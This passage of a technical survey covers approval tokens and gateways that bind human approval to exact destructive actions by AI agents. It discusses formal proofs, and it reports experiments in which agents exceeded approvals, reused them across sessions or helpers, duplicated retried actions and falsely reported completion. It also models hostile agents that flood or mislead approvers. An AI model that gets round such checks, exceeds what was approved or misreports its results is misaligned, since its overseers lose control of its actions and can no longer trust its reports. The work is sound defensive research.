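| Approver | The developer | Approval by someone without the authority |
| Executor | This agent's session | Use by another agent or session |
| Random number used once (nonce) | A long random value | A second use |
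| Expiry | 10:17, 15 minutes after the approval | Use after the situation has probably changed |
| Preconditions, inside the record | No connections to the staging database | Running when a stated condition no longer holds |

The 15-minute period is a compromise. A shorter period leaves less time for the situation to change, but an agent busy with a long test run may miss it. Because the period starts with the approval, a job that submits a request at 3 a.m. can still use its token when somebody approves the request at 9 a.m.

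IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an individual's proposal rather than an adopted internet standard, lists similar fields for the approver to sign. It adds a reference to the policy, so an auditor can later check which rules applied. It also lets a policy require several approvers, which would support the UT Austin slides' rule that deleting data needs two people.

When the agent presents the token, the gateway runs a check like this one:

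```
redeem(token, plan, caller, now):
    record = build_record(plan)
    deny unless the token's signature is valid
    deny unless token.approver may approve this record
    deny unless sha256(standard_form(record)) == token.digest
    deny unless caller == token.executor
    deny unless now < token.expiry
    deny unless every precondition in the record holds

    in one indivisible step:
        deny if token.nonce is in the used list
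        add token.nonce, approver and digest to the used list

    result = apply the gateway's stored copy of the plan
    save a receipt with the token, the record and the result
```

In the example, the check gives these results:

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| 10:06, a new plan that includes the colleague's encryption change | Denied, because the digest is different |
| 10:07, the approved plan | Runs and deletes only the staging database |
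| 10:08, the same token again | Denied, because the nonce is in the used list |
| 10:18, if the agent has not used the token before | Denied, because the token has expired |

The denial at 10:06 doesn't use up the token, because the request fails before the gateway marks the nonce as used. Even a new plan with the same single deletion would need a new approval, since the saved file would be different. *Agenra* also requires a new approval when the same content arrives under a new reference. The developer has to answer an extra prompt, but the gateway doesn't have to determine whether two plans are equivalent.

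Terraform would reject the second use anyway, because applying the plan makes it stale. A deletion request sent directly to a hosting company has no such protection, so in that case the list of used tokens prevents a repeat.

The gateway has to look up the nonce and mark it as used in one indivisible step. Otherwise, if two requests with the same nonce arrive together, the gateway could find it unused both times and let both run. A database can prevent this with a rule that each nonce can be stored only once. If a company runs several gateways, they need to share one list of used nonces.

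The gateway marks the token as used before it runs the plan. If it crashes between the two steps, the plan doesn't run and the developer has to approve it again. With the opposite order, a crash just after the deletion would leave a working token behind. The token therefore permits at most one attempt and doesn't guarantee that the attempt succeeds. *Agenra* uses the same order and counts a permit as used even if the tool fails. After a timeout, the agent should check with the provider what happened before it requests another approval.

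Adding the approver and the digest in the same step ensures that no action runs without a record of who approved it. *ADR-132* (2026), a design note for the web publishing system TYPO3, describes a defect in which the software logged a warning and carried on when it failed to save an approval. A destructive call could therefore run with no record of who had approved it.

The token leaves a small gap between check and use, because somebody could still connect to the staging database just after the gateway has checked the preconditions.

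### Keys and credentials outside the agent's reach

All of this depends on who can create a valid token. The gateway can protect the token with a message authentication code (MAC), a short code computed from the token's fields and a secret key. To check the token, the gateway repeats the calculation with the same key, so anyone who can check a MAC can also create one.

Wang uses this method in his prototype. His code covers seven fields: the person who gave the approval, the agent, the session, the tool, a digest of the arguments, the scope and the expiry. There is no nonce, and the check looks for a matching token that has not expired or been revoked. The token therefore limits who can use an approval and for how long, but allows it to be used more than once.

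With a public-key signature, the approver's device signs the token with a private key that stays on the device. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which cannot create signatures. Either method stops an agent from making its own token, as long as the agent cannot access the secret key.

The difference between a shared-key code and a signature matters if someone later disputes the approval. A shared-key code shows only that someone with the key created it, which could include the company running the gateway. A signature from the developer's phone is evidence that the approval came from that phone. Receipts in the IETF draft are meant to be checkable by people outside the company, so they need signatures. A shared key is probably enough for a small team that trusts its own gateway.

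Protecting the key is harder than choosing the method. Wang's prototype stores the key in a file owned by the same operating-system user as the agent. The protocol never sends the key to the agent, but Wang acknowledges that an agent could read the file. He recommends a separate service account, a secrets manager or dedicated hardware for real use.

The agent also must not have a credential that works without the token, because it could use that credential to bypass the gateway, just as it could bypass a policy engine.

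*SUDP* (2026), short for Secret-Use Delegation Protocol, is built around this separation. A custodian holds the secret, checks the user's approval and performs the one approved operation itself. The agent can trigger the operation but never receives the secret. In the staging example, the gateway would hold the credential that can delete databases, and the agent would have a read-only one, which is enough to compute a plan.

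The most laborious part of adopting tokens is probably removing credentials from machines where developers have found them convenient for years. Developers also have to remove forgotten credentials from old project files.

### One action or a bounded class of actions

Approving every action separately becomes tiresome when an agent repeats the same action. A grant instead approves a class of actions in advance. Schneider's rule is that deletions must never outnumber approvals. Under this rule, a token adds one approval, and a grant adds one for each use it allows.

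The safety of a grant depends on what it leaves unspecified. Wang's tokens can cover an allow rule such as `Bash(npm run test *)`. Nobody knows the exact command when the user approves the rule, so the token contains a digest of the pattern rather than of the command. The token also limits the agent, the session and the time, but it allows every command that matches the pattern.

Kodathala and colleagues' grants fix much more, keeping every argument at its approved value except fields that the grant explicitly allows to vary within a limit. Only amounts and short free text can vary, never recipients, accounts, file paths or web addresses. A grant also has an expiry and a maximum number of uses, and it applies to one tool in one session.

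This works well for payments, where "up to €50 to this supplier, three times" is a useful permission. It is less useful for deletions, where the danger depends almost entirely on what is deleted. A developer could allow ten deletions of `/home/ana/shop/build` in one session, but could not give a general permission to delete any temporary database. That restriction seems right, since many of the losses described earlier came from deleting the wrong target during a clean-up.

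### Seven properties and a reference design

In *Approve What, Exactly?*, published in October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues break down their two conditions for an approval into seven properties:

| Property | Requirement | In the staging example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent independence | Nothing under the agent's control can produce or answer the approval | The developer approves on her phone, not in the agent's terminal |
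| Effect binding | The action that runs has the digest that the approver signed | A plan that also deletes production fails the check |
| Freshness and single use | Each approval has a nonce and an expiry and causes at most one execution | The second request fails |
| Trusted rendering | Trusted code writes the approval text from the action itself, and different actions never look the same | The screen lists every deletion in the plan |
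| Non-repudiation | A third party can verify which digest the approver's device signed | An auditor can check the approval a year later |
| Scope integrity | A grant covers only what the approver fixed, within its limits | A grant for one folder doesn't extend to another |
| Flood resistance | The agent cannot obtain approval by sending many requests | The developer gets one request at a time |

Independence depends on where the approval takes place, not on the technology. A passkey (a signing key protected by a fingerprint or PIN) gives no such independence if it is on the agent's own machine.

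Kodathala and colleagues built ASU (Agent Step-Up), a reference design with all seven. They describe it as deliberately conventional. Like *SUDP* and a Microsoft design, it ties an approval to a digest of the action. It adds a second device, strict rules for the approval screen and the narrow grants described above.

The agent sends its call to the ASU gateway, which returns allow, deny or a request for approval. If approval is needed, the agent receives only an identifier. The user opens the gateway's page on a phone and sees a card that the gateway wrote from the stored action. The phone's passkey signs the digest together with the identifier and a nonce. When the agent sends the identifier back, the gateway marks the approval as used and runs the stored action. If the agent resends its arguments and they differ from the stored ones, the gateway runs nothing.

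ASU can also issue a signed token that expires quickly and leave the action to another service, which checks the token and prevents a second use. This would suit a hosting company that wants proof of approval with each deletion request.

The title of the approval card lists every recipient, account, web address and file path. The card marks inline scripts as a risk and puts the agent's explanation in a box labelled untrusted. If a tool has a fixed list of permitted arguments, the gateway refuses any others. Tools without such a list always need approval.

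ASU would not make `terraform apply` safe by itself. The card shows only the call's contents, so if the call contains just the name of a plan file, the developer sees just that name. A team would have to define a tool whose arguments include the plan's digest and its list of changes, as in the intent record above.

The default limits also don't suit ordinary coding. ASU accepts at most six calls a minute from each session. It requires a new approval once a user's agents have made five changes of any kind within ten minutes, even if a grant covers them. A coding agent can easily edit five files in that time. A team would therefore send only destructive actions through the gateway, or raise the limits.

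The gateway is about 5,600 lines of Python, not counting the libraries it uses. Anderson required a reference monitor to be small enough to analyse completely, which is much more realistic at this size than it was for the Honeywell operating system.

### Related mechanisms in existing products

Amazon's storage service S3 can keep old versions of each file, so an ordinary deletion leaves them in place. With MFA Delete switched on, permanently deleting a version also requires a six-digit code from a separate device. The agent cannot generate that code, but the code depends only on the time and a secret in the device, so it is the same whether the request deletes an old log or the only backup. Kodathala and colleagues class such one-time codes as approvals without binding.

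**OAuth backchannel approval.** OAuth is the usual standard for giving an app limited access to an account. Its CIBA extension lets an app request approval on the user's phone, and its Rich Authorization Requests extension adds structured details, such as an amount or a target. Kodathala and colleagues say that the two together already let users approve individual agent actions. However, the approval produces a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it, rather than the user's signature over the details. The requesting system also supplies those details, so the protection depends on that system describing the action correctly and on the service comparing the details with what it is about to do.

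**Microsoft's action-bound approval.** Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit adds controls such as policy enforcement and sandboxing to agents (Microsoft, 2026). Its design decision ADR 0030 specifies an approval that covers a digest of the whole action and works once. Under the decision, the action doesn't run if validation fails, and a language model's output doesn't count as human approval.

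Kodathala and colleagues call Microsoft's version the strongest outside design they tested. They found that its binding works, but it leaves the approval screen and the choice of device to the surrounding application. They also found that, in the standard form, Microsoft's toolkit writes decimal numbers in Python's own format, so a checker written in another language would compute a different digest for three of five sample numbers. The mismatch causes a refusal, not a wrong approval, but it would still puzzle the developer. Storing amounts as whole cents avoids it.

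| Mechanism | Covers the exact action | Works only once | Approver's signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 MFA Delete | No | The code is valid only briefly | No |
| OAuth backchannel approval with details | If the service checks the details | Depends on the service | No |
| Microsoft's ADR 0030 | Yes | Yes | No |
| ASU | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For a company mainly worried about mistakes, MFA Delete may be the most useful of the four, because Amazon enforces it at the storage service and an agent that misjudges a clean-up has no code to send. A digest matters more when agents request many deletions, since the person supplying the codes may confuse one request with another.

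### What the formal proof establishes

Tests of a token cover only the cases that somebody thought of, so Kodathala and colleagues also analysed ASU with Tamarin, a program that proves statements about security protocols or finds counterexamples. The user describes the protocol as a set of rules, and Tamarin checks every order in which they could apply, for any number of sessions.

In their model the hostile agent sees every answer from the gateway and can send any message it can construct, but it cannot break the cryptography. The model relies on three assumptions:

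- **Reading the card.** The person decides from the trusted part of the card and not from the agent's explanation.
- **Closed enrolment.** Only the owner of the device can register a user's first passkey.
- **An honest page.** The page shows the card that belongs to the digest it gives the device to sign. This has to be an assumption because passkey devices don't display what they sign.

The main results need different assumptions:

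| What Tamarin proved | Assumptions it needs |
|---|---|
| Each approval leads to at most one execution | None of the three |
| A grant never exceeds its maximum number of uses | None of the three |
| If an action runs, the approver's device signed its digest | Closed enrolment |
| If a third party accepts a receipt, the device signed exactly that digest | Closed enrolment |
| If an action runs, the person approved that action beforehand | All three |
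| If an action runs under a grant, the person approved the grant and the action is within its limits | All three |

The gateway alone enforces single use, so proving it requires no assumptions about people or devices. The statement that matters most to the developer, that nothing runs unless she approved it, depends on all three assumptions. When Kodathala and colleagues removed each assumption in turn, Tamarin found a counterexample to at least one statement that depends on it.

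A gateway that never runs anything would satisfy all of these statements, so Tamarin also confirmed that approved actions can run in the model. In tests of weaker designs, removing the step that marks an approval as used broke only the single-use result. Replacing the passkey with a shared-key code broke only the result about third parties, which is consistent with the difference between the two methods described above. All 53 statements, across seven models, came out as expected.

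Other work proves less or relies on stronger conditions. *Agenra* proves that each permit leads to at most one local call if every call passes through the monitor and the monitor handles calls one at a time. According to Kodathala and colleagues, *SUDP* only sketches its proofs and leaves a machine-checked analysis for later.

The ASU model has no clock, so the proof doesn't show that late requests are rejected. That depends on ordinary code and tests. The model also doesn't cover free text in grants, and none of the main results concerns flooding.

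The model also represents an action as a few symbols, such as a tool, a target and an amount. It does not cover whether an intent record lists everything a Terraform plan will do. If a plan starts a script, the proof covers the approved digest but not the script's effects.

Nobody has proved that the Python code follows the model. As evidence that it does, Kodathala and colleagues offer 410 test functions, including one that checks that different actions produce different cards. Such tests are useful, but small omissions can undo a sound design. In TYPO3, one approval screen checked the digest of what the reviewer had seen, but another screen for the same kind of approval returned no digest. Wang reports that the part of his prototype that issues tokens after a live approval doesn't itself check that anybody approved. Both mistakes are in the connections between components, which a model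 of the protocol can easily leave out.

The proof doesn't cover the approver's judgement either, so every proved statement still holds when the developer approves the wrong deletion.

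## Experiments on what tokens prevent and miss

Three studies published between August and October 2026 examined questions that the formal proof does not answer: what an approved command does in a project, how agents react to an unclear result, and how approvers decide.

### An approved commit that included too much

In September 2026, Wang tested Claude Code on harmless tasks with no planted instructions. Before each run, he approved something narrow in the settings, such as one exact command. He also set up something the approval did not cover, such as a marked file, so he could tell when the agent's actions went beyond the approval. He collected 19 or 20 valid runs for each kind of failure.

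One test used Git, in which a developer first selects changes, known as staging, and then commits them to the project's history. The approved command was `git commit -m "wip"`, which normally commits only staged changes. However, the project had a pre-commit hook, a script that Git runs before each commit. (Git hooks are separate from the harness hooks that check an agent's calls.) This script staged every changed file, including a file of scratch notes unrelated to the task.

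The notes ended up in the commit in 9 of 20 runs (45%). In eight of the nine, the agent ran exactly the approved command, and in the other it added a harmless status check. In ten more runs, the agent tried a more careful command that committed only the file it had worked on, but the harness refused it because it differed from the approved one.

Because there were only 20 runs, the true rate in this setting could be from about 26% to 66%. The measured rate is also weak evidence about ordinary projects, because Wang chose a script that would cause the problem. An unwanted commit is usually easy to undo, but the same mechanism can destroy data, as in the `make migrate` task described earlier.

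### What the token changed

Wang then tested whether his token would have prevented such failures. He fed the recorded calls from 118 runs to the token check, without running the agent again, and counted the runs in which the failure would still have happened.

| Kind of failure | What happened in the test | Without the token | With the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | A helper agent used the main agent's approval | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
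| Session | A later session used an approval assigned to an earlier one | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Scope | An approved test command read a file the approval did not mention | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Arguments | The approved commit included the notes | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Description | The text describing a command left out the file it touched | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Tool | The agent tried to reach the network through an unapproved tool | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |

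The token prevented the delegation and session failures because it records which agent and session an approval belongs to. Both results are statistically significant (p < 0.0001). The token prevented only one argument failure, the run with the added status check, because the token check required an exact match and Claude Code's own check did not. This one-failure difference is not statistically significant.

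Wang's definition of a failure explains why the other cases remained. Let $G$ be the approval, $c$ the agent's call and $\sigma$ the state of the machine, including any scripts in the project. An approval fails if the harness runs $c$ without asking again and

$$\neg D_G(c) \quad\text{or}\quad E(c,\sigma) \not\subseteq \mathrm{Perm}_G(c).$$

$D_G(c)$ means that the call matches the approval. $E(c,\sigma)$ is the set of effects the call has, and $\mathrm{Perm}_G(c)$ is the set of effects the approval permits. The token check compares recorded fields, so the only failure it can detect is a call that doesn't match the approval. In the commit example, the command, agent and session all match, and the extra file enters the commit only when Git runs the script, after the check has finished.

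A stricter comparison of the text would not help, because the command was identical to the approved one. Checking whether the project had changed since the approval would not help either, because the script was already there. Somebody would have had to work out what the script does before approving the command. Wang did not attempt this and calls it the most concrete open problem.

The token's success with delegation depends on Wang's written policy, which counts a helper agent's use of the main agent's approval as a failure. A developer who asks an agent to divide up a job may want its helpers to use the same approvals, and the token would then block work the developer wants. In six live runs of the delegation and session tests, the check denied every call that used the approval from the wrong agent or session, but none of the sessions finished its task. Wang did not test whether the token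 can allow legitimate delegation while blocking the rest.

The session result is weaker still. Claude Code's permanent rules don't record the session in which a user created them, so Wang gave the token an invented earlier session. The test therefore shows only that the check rejects a mismatch, not how the token would handle a real approval that a user gave last week and still wants to apply.

The study is a working draft and covers only one harness and one model. Every run in the main study also received extra plug-in instructions and a summary of an earlier session, which may have influenced the agent. Wang tried to repeat the tests on Codex, but his hook never ran in Codex's non-interactive mode, so he could not observe any approvals. No independent replication seems to have appeared yet.

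### Approving effects as well as commands

In *Agent Approval Laundering*, a separate team (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap with a different method. They compared 111 approval records with what happened when the approved commands ran, sorting effects into six broad classes, such as file changes and network access. In 40 cases, the record left out at least one class of effect that occurred.

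In one case, an agent asked to install the packages for Vite, a tool for building websites. The approval record correctly named the install command and showed that it would start a process, but did not show that the installation would run another script and write files in the project.

Much of the missing information was available before the commands ran. General knowledge of what each command does reduced the number of incomplete records from 40 to 17, and the project's configuration reduced it to 13. Zhang and colleagues then predicted the effects of 17 other workflows and added the predictions to the approval records. The predictions were exactly right for 13 workflows, compared with 9 for predictions based only on the command. The number of unrecorded effects fell from 10 to 3.

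These records would still be too vague for deletions. "Writes files" describes both saving a log and emptying a folder, so the record would have to name the files or tables at risk. A Terraform plan does this for infrastructure, but most shell commands don't produce one.

The problem also occurs in products, not just test projects. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) reviews published security advisories and identifies twelve cases in which a product caused an effect beyond what the approval named, displayed or recorded. None of the twelve required anything to change between the approval and the action.

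Caper, the container-based system that Wu and colleagues built, lets the approver see a command's effects instead of having to predict them. It records the processes the command starts, its file operations and its attempts to use the network, and holds back the output until the approver decides. In the commit example, the record would show the script starting a second Git process to stage every file.

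Caper doesn't run the command again after approval, so the approver judges effects that have already occurred in the container. This doesn't help with commands that act on a cloud database, because the container cannot reach it.

### One approval and two tokens

A single-use token can also fail when an agent doesn't know whether its action succeeded. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who approves a $500 transfer once. The system issues a token and the transfer succeeds, but the confirmation gets lost, so the agent asks again. The system's only record is that the first token was used, so it issues a second one for the same approval, and the user pays $1,000.

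Xu and colleagues call this semantic replay. Each token works only once, as intended, but the system doesn't record that the user's approval has been used. This can happen without an attacker because agents often retry after a timeout, start over with a new plan or resume after a crash.

Repeating a deletion is often harmless, because the second request finds nothing to delete. It is dangerous if the request describes its target by position. For example, running "Delete the oldest backup" twice removes two backups. A repeated request can also delete a new database created since under the old name. An intent record should therefore include the target's permanent identifier where the provider has one.

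In the gateway described earlier, a second token requires a second approval, so the developer would see the repeated request. But she may not know that the first deletion succeeded, and might approve a second. The risk is greater in systems that store an approval and automatically issue tokens from it.

Kodathala and colleagues found a related weakness in existing agent frameworks. In five of the seven approval mechanisms they could test for repeated use, an approved action ran a second time after someone restored the agent's saved state to an earlier point and resumed the run. The record that the approval had been used was part of the saved state, so restoring an earlier version erased it.

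### A durable record of the approval

Xu and colleagues' solution, CapLease, keeps a record of the approval in a database that outlasts any token and any agent session:

$$r = (\sigma, e, b, \chi, t_i, t_e, \nu)$$

Here $\sigma$ identifies the action by its user, operation, full arguments and target (it is unrelated to Wang's $\sigma$). The event $e$ is the user's confirmation of the action, and $b$ is the number of times the action may run. The context $\chi$ specifies which agent may run it and in which session and task. The times $t_i$ and $t_e$ limit how long the approval is valid, and $\nu$ is the record's permanent number.

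The database accepts only one record for each combination of action and confirmation. If the agent asks again after a timeout, it gets the existing record back. Starting a new session or passing the job to a helper agent does not create a new allowance either.

Each permitted use goes through three states:

1. **Issued.** The user has approved the action, and nothing has run. The approval can still be withdrawn.
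2. **Prepared.** The system has claimed this use in one indivisible step, so no other agent can claim it. It attaches an idempotency key, a fixed label that tells the receiving service which requests are repeats, and sends the action.
3. **Committed.** The service has returned a receipt with the same key.

The system needs the prepared state because its database and the outside service cannot update their records in a single step. Suppose the system sends the request to delete the staging database at 10:07 and crashes before the reply arrives. After the restart, the record is still marked "prepared", so the system sends the same request with the same key. If the service has already deleted the staging database, it returns the earlier result, and if it never received the first request, it carries out the deletion now.

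The simpler gateway would treat the token as used and require a new approval after such a crash. CapLease saves the developer that step but depends on a service that keeps a record of keys.

Xu and colleagues express the protection as three bounds. $N_{\text{issue}}$ counts the uses the system makes available, $N_{\text{admit}}$ the uses it lets through to the service, and $N_{\text{effect}}$ the times the action actually takes effect:

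$$N_{\text{issue}} \le b, \qquad N_{\text{admit}} \le b, \qquad N_{\text{effect}} \le b.$$

The database can enforce the bounds on issuing and admission by itself. The bound on effects also requires the receiving service to ignore duplicate requests. Otherwise, a request resent after a crash may take effect twice, even though the database counts it as one use.

If the service doesn't support keys, the system can check whether the action has succeeded before retrying it. According to *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), this leaves a small window in which duplicates can still occur. The keys in that paper include a time period, so recalculating the key for a retry in a later period could produce a different one. CapLease instead calculates the key from the record number, which stays the same however late the retry comes.

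A durable record also makes it possible to withdraw an approval. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* tested agents whose permission ended before their action ran. Without a check just before execution, the unauthorised action took effect in all three runs with each of four models. Adding that check blocked every such action.

### How often agents ask twice

Xu and colleagues measured how often agents repeat a request. They tested 282 high-risk actions with four kinds of uncertain result and three model families, running each combination three times (10,152 runs in total). Agents asked for an equivalent action again in 4,036 runs (39.8%).

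| Uncertain result | Runs in which the agent asked again |
|---|---|
| Lost confirmation | 58% |
| Timeout | 46% |
| Ambiguous reply | 31% |
| Delegation or restart | 24% |

A system that tracked only the tokens rejected every used token but issued a new one for each of the 4,036 repeated requests, whereas CapLease issued none. A version that kept the same database records without giving the agent a detailed token did equally well, so the protection comes from the records, not the token's form.

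The researchers also stopped the system at twelve points and restarted it, in 12,000 crash schedules. No action ran more often than approved as long as the receiving service ignored duplicates. In a control test with a service that didn't, some actions took effect twice. In a separate test, CapLease let agents use every approval as often as the user had allowed, up to ten times, so it did not prevent extra runs by refusing legitimate work.

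The record helps only if the system recognises when two requests would do the same thing. Xu and colleagues tested this on 324 pairs of differently written calls with the same effect. Without rules for each tool, 13.9% of the pairs got past the check because the system treated them as different actions. With such rules, 0.9% did. In another 324 pairs, the system never treated calls with different effects as the same. The tests used structured calls to 27 tools, and shell commands would be much harder to compare.

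Correct information about the tools matters even more. When the researchers wrongly marked tools that make changes as read-only, 97% of their security test cases ended in an unsafe action. A team that adds a deletion tool therefore has to label it correctly before any of this protection applies.

Xu and colleagues report that *SUDP*, the protocol in which a custodian holds the secret, blocked reuse of a grant but issued a new one for every repeated request. However, Kodathala and colleagues describe each *SUDP* grant as needing a new confirmation on the user's device. If so, a repeated request would at least go back to the user, and the result may reflect how Xu and colleagues set up the comparison.

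The study also provides some evidence on what to tell an agent after a denial. On 100 tasks that included an attack, agents safely completed 9 at first, 37 when the denial came with structured feedback, and 55 when they used the stated reason to make a new plan. This supports explaining a block and suggesting an alternative, as filters such as dcg do.

### When checking before a retry is enough

Xu and colleagues tested their own design. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) is an independent study of the same problem, using 25,930 simulated runs with nine models, three commercial or open-source harnesses and a minimal one. The agents worked with services such as payments, email, support tickets and databases, and were usually told to do everything exactly once.

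When only the confirmation was lost and the agent could look up what had happened, the strongest models duplicated an action in 0.5% of runs and weaker models in 18%. These rates are far below the 58% that Xu and colleagues found for lost confirmations, but Li counted duplicate effects, whereas Xu and colleagues counted repeated requests. The ability to look up what had happened and the instruction to act only once probably also explain much of the gap. The 39.8% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a careful agent would repeat an action.

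Checking whether an action has already happened before retrying it doesn't prevent duplicates when the first request is still on its way. In that case, the same strong models duplicated the action in 56% of runs. They found that nothing had happened and tried again, and then the first request took effect as well.

Li proves that no strategy based only on checking can avoid this unless the agent knows the longest possible delay. The agent cannot tell a lost request from a late one. An agent that always completes the task must eventually retry after a lost request, so it will also retry after one that is late enough. In the staging example, the agent might look up the database, see that it still exists and request a second deletion while the first is under way.

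Keys helped much more. When every service accepted them, agents used them in 98% of runs and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In all the remaining duplicate cases, the agent had either sent its first request without a key or changed the key for the retry. Software that attaches the key automatically prevents both mistakes. The result agrees with Xu and colleagues' finding that the receiving service has to cooperate, although Li's tasks mostly involved creating or sending things rather than deleting them.

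Users can't rely on the agent to report the problem. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, it said that it had completed the task.

*AID-Guard* (2026) describes a related design in which each approval leads either to one effect or to confirmed evidence that none occurred. Like the token gateway, it works only if no credential lets the agent bypass the checkpoint.

### Approvals based on a description or on the action

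Even an exact, single-use approval depends on what the approver reads. Kodathala and colleagues tested this by having 15 language models from nine companies act as approvers. Each model received the user's original request and had to approve or deny one action. The test included 23 altered actions and 11 harmless near misses, such as an unusually large payment that the user had requested.

The models saw each action in three versions. One contained only the agent's description. Another was a card the gateway generated from the action itself, with the agent's explanation in a box labelled untrusted. The third was the same card without the explanation. The agent's description might, for example, name the file the user wanted deleted, while the card showed that the action would delete a different one.

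| | Agent's description | Card generated from the action |
|---|---|---|
| Altered actions the models refused | 30% | 98% |
| Range across the 15 models | 13% to 52% | 90% to 100% |
| Harmless near misses the models refused | 0% | 16% |

Every model detected more altered actions with the card. The improvement is large because even a perfect approver cannot object to a change that the description leaves out.

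In 88 of the 103 false refusals, the model objected to placeholders such as "<report placeholder>", which the researchers had used in place of the contents of test messages. Without those refusals, the false refusal rate would be about 2% instead of 16%. The other 15 all concerned the same payment, so neither figure is a good estimate for everyday work. But the placeholders cannot explain the better detection. Detection with the card would still be 92% if every refusal of an altered action that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss.

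Removing the agent's explanation from the card changed at most 2 of 34 decisions for any model. This differs from Anthropic's experience with its judge, perhaps because Kodathala and colleagues' approvers had a precise user request to compare with the card, while Anthropic's judge often has to interpret a vague one. Leaving out the explanation seems safer, since these approvers lost almost nothing without it.

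The approvers in this study were language models or simple simulations of people, so it doesn't measure how often real people would notice a change. An accurate display doesn't guarantee careful reading, as Anthropic's study of paid testers showed. There were also only 34 requests, all written by hand, and the researchers had designed the card they were testing.

In the study's scripted attacks, tying the approval to the exact action reliably prevented that action from being changed or repeated later, but a simulated approver still agreed to persistent requests about half the time.

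### The second device

ASU shows an approval card on the user's phone. Kodathala and colleagues compared this with showing the same card in a trusted window on the computer where the agent runs. The results were identical in 137 of 140 combinations of scenario and simulated approver. The other three differed because only the phone version offered grants for similar actions.

This result was almost inevitable, because none of the experiments let the agent take control of the computer's display, which is the case a phone protects against. The experiments also did not test the phone's other advantage, which is that its signature gives an auditor evidence of who approved the action.

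For a developer who mainly worries about mistakes, a confirmation window on the same laptop is probably enough if the agent cannot click or type in it. Confirming on a phone is worth the extra effort when the agent works on production systems and a compromised laptop could be used to approve the requests it sends.
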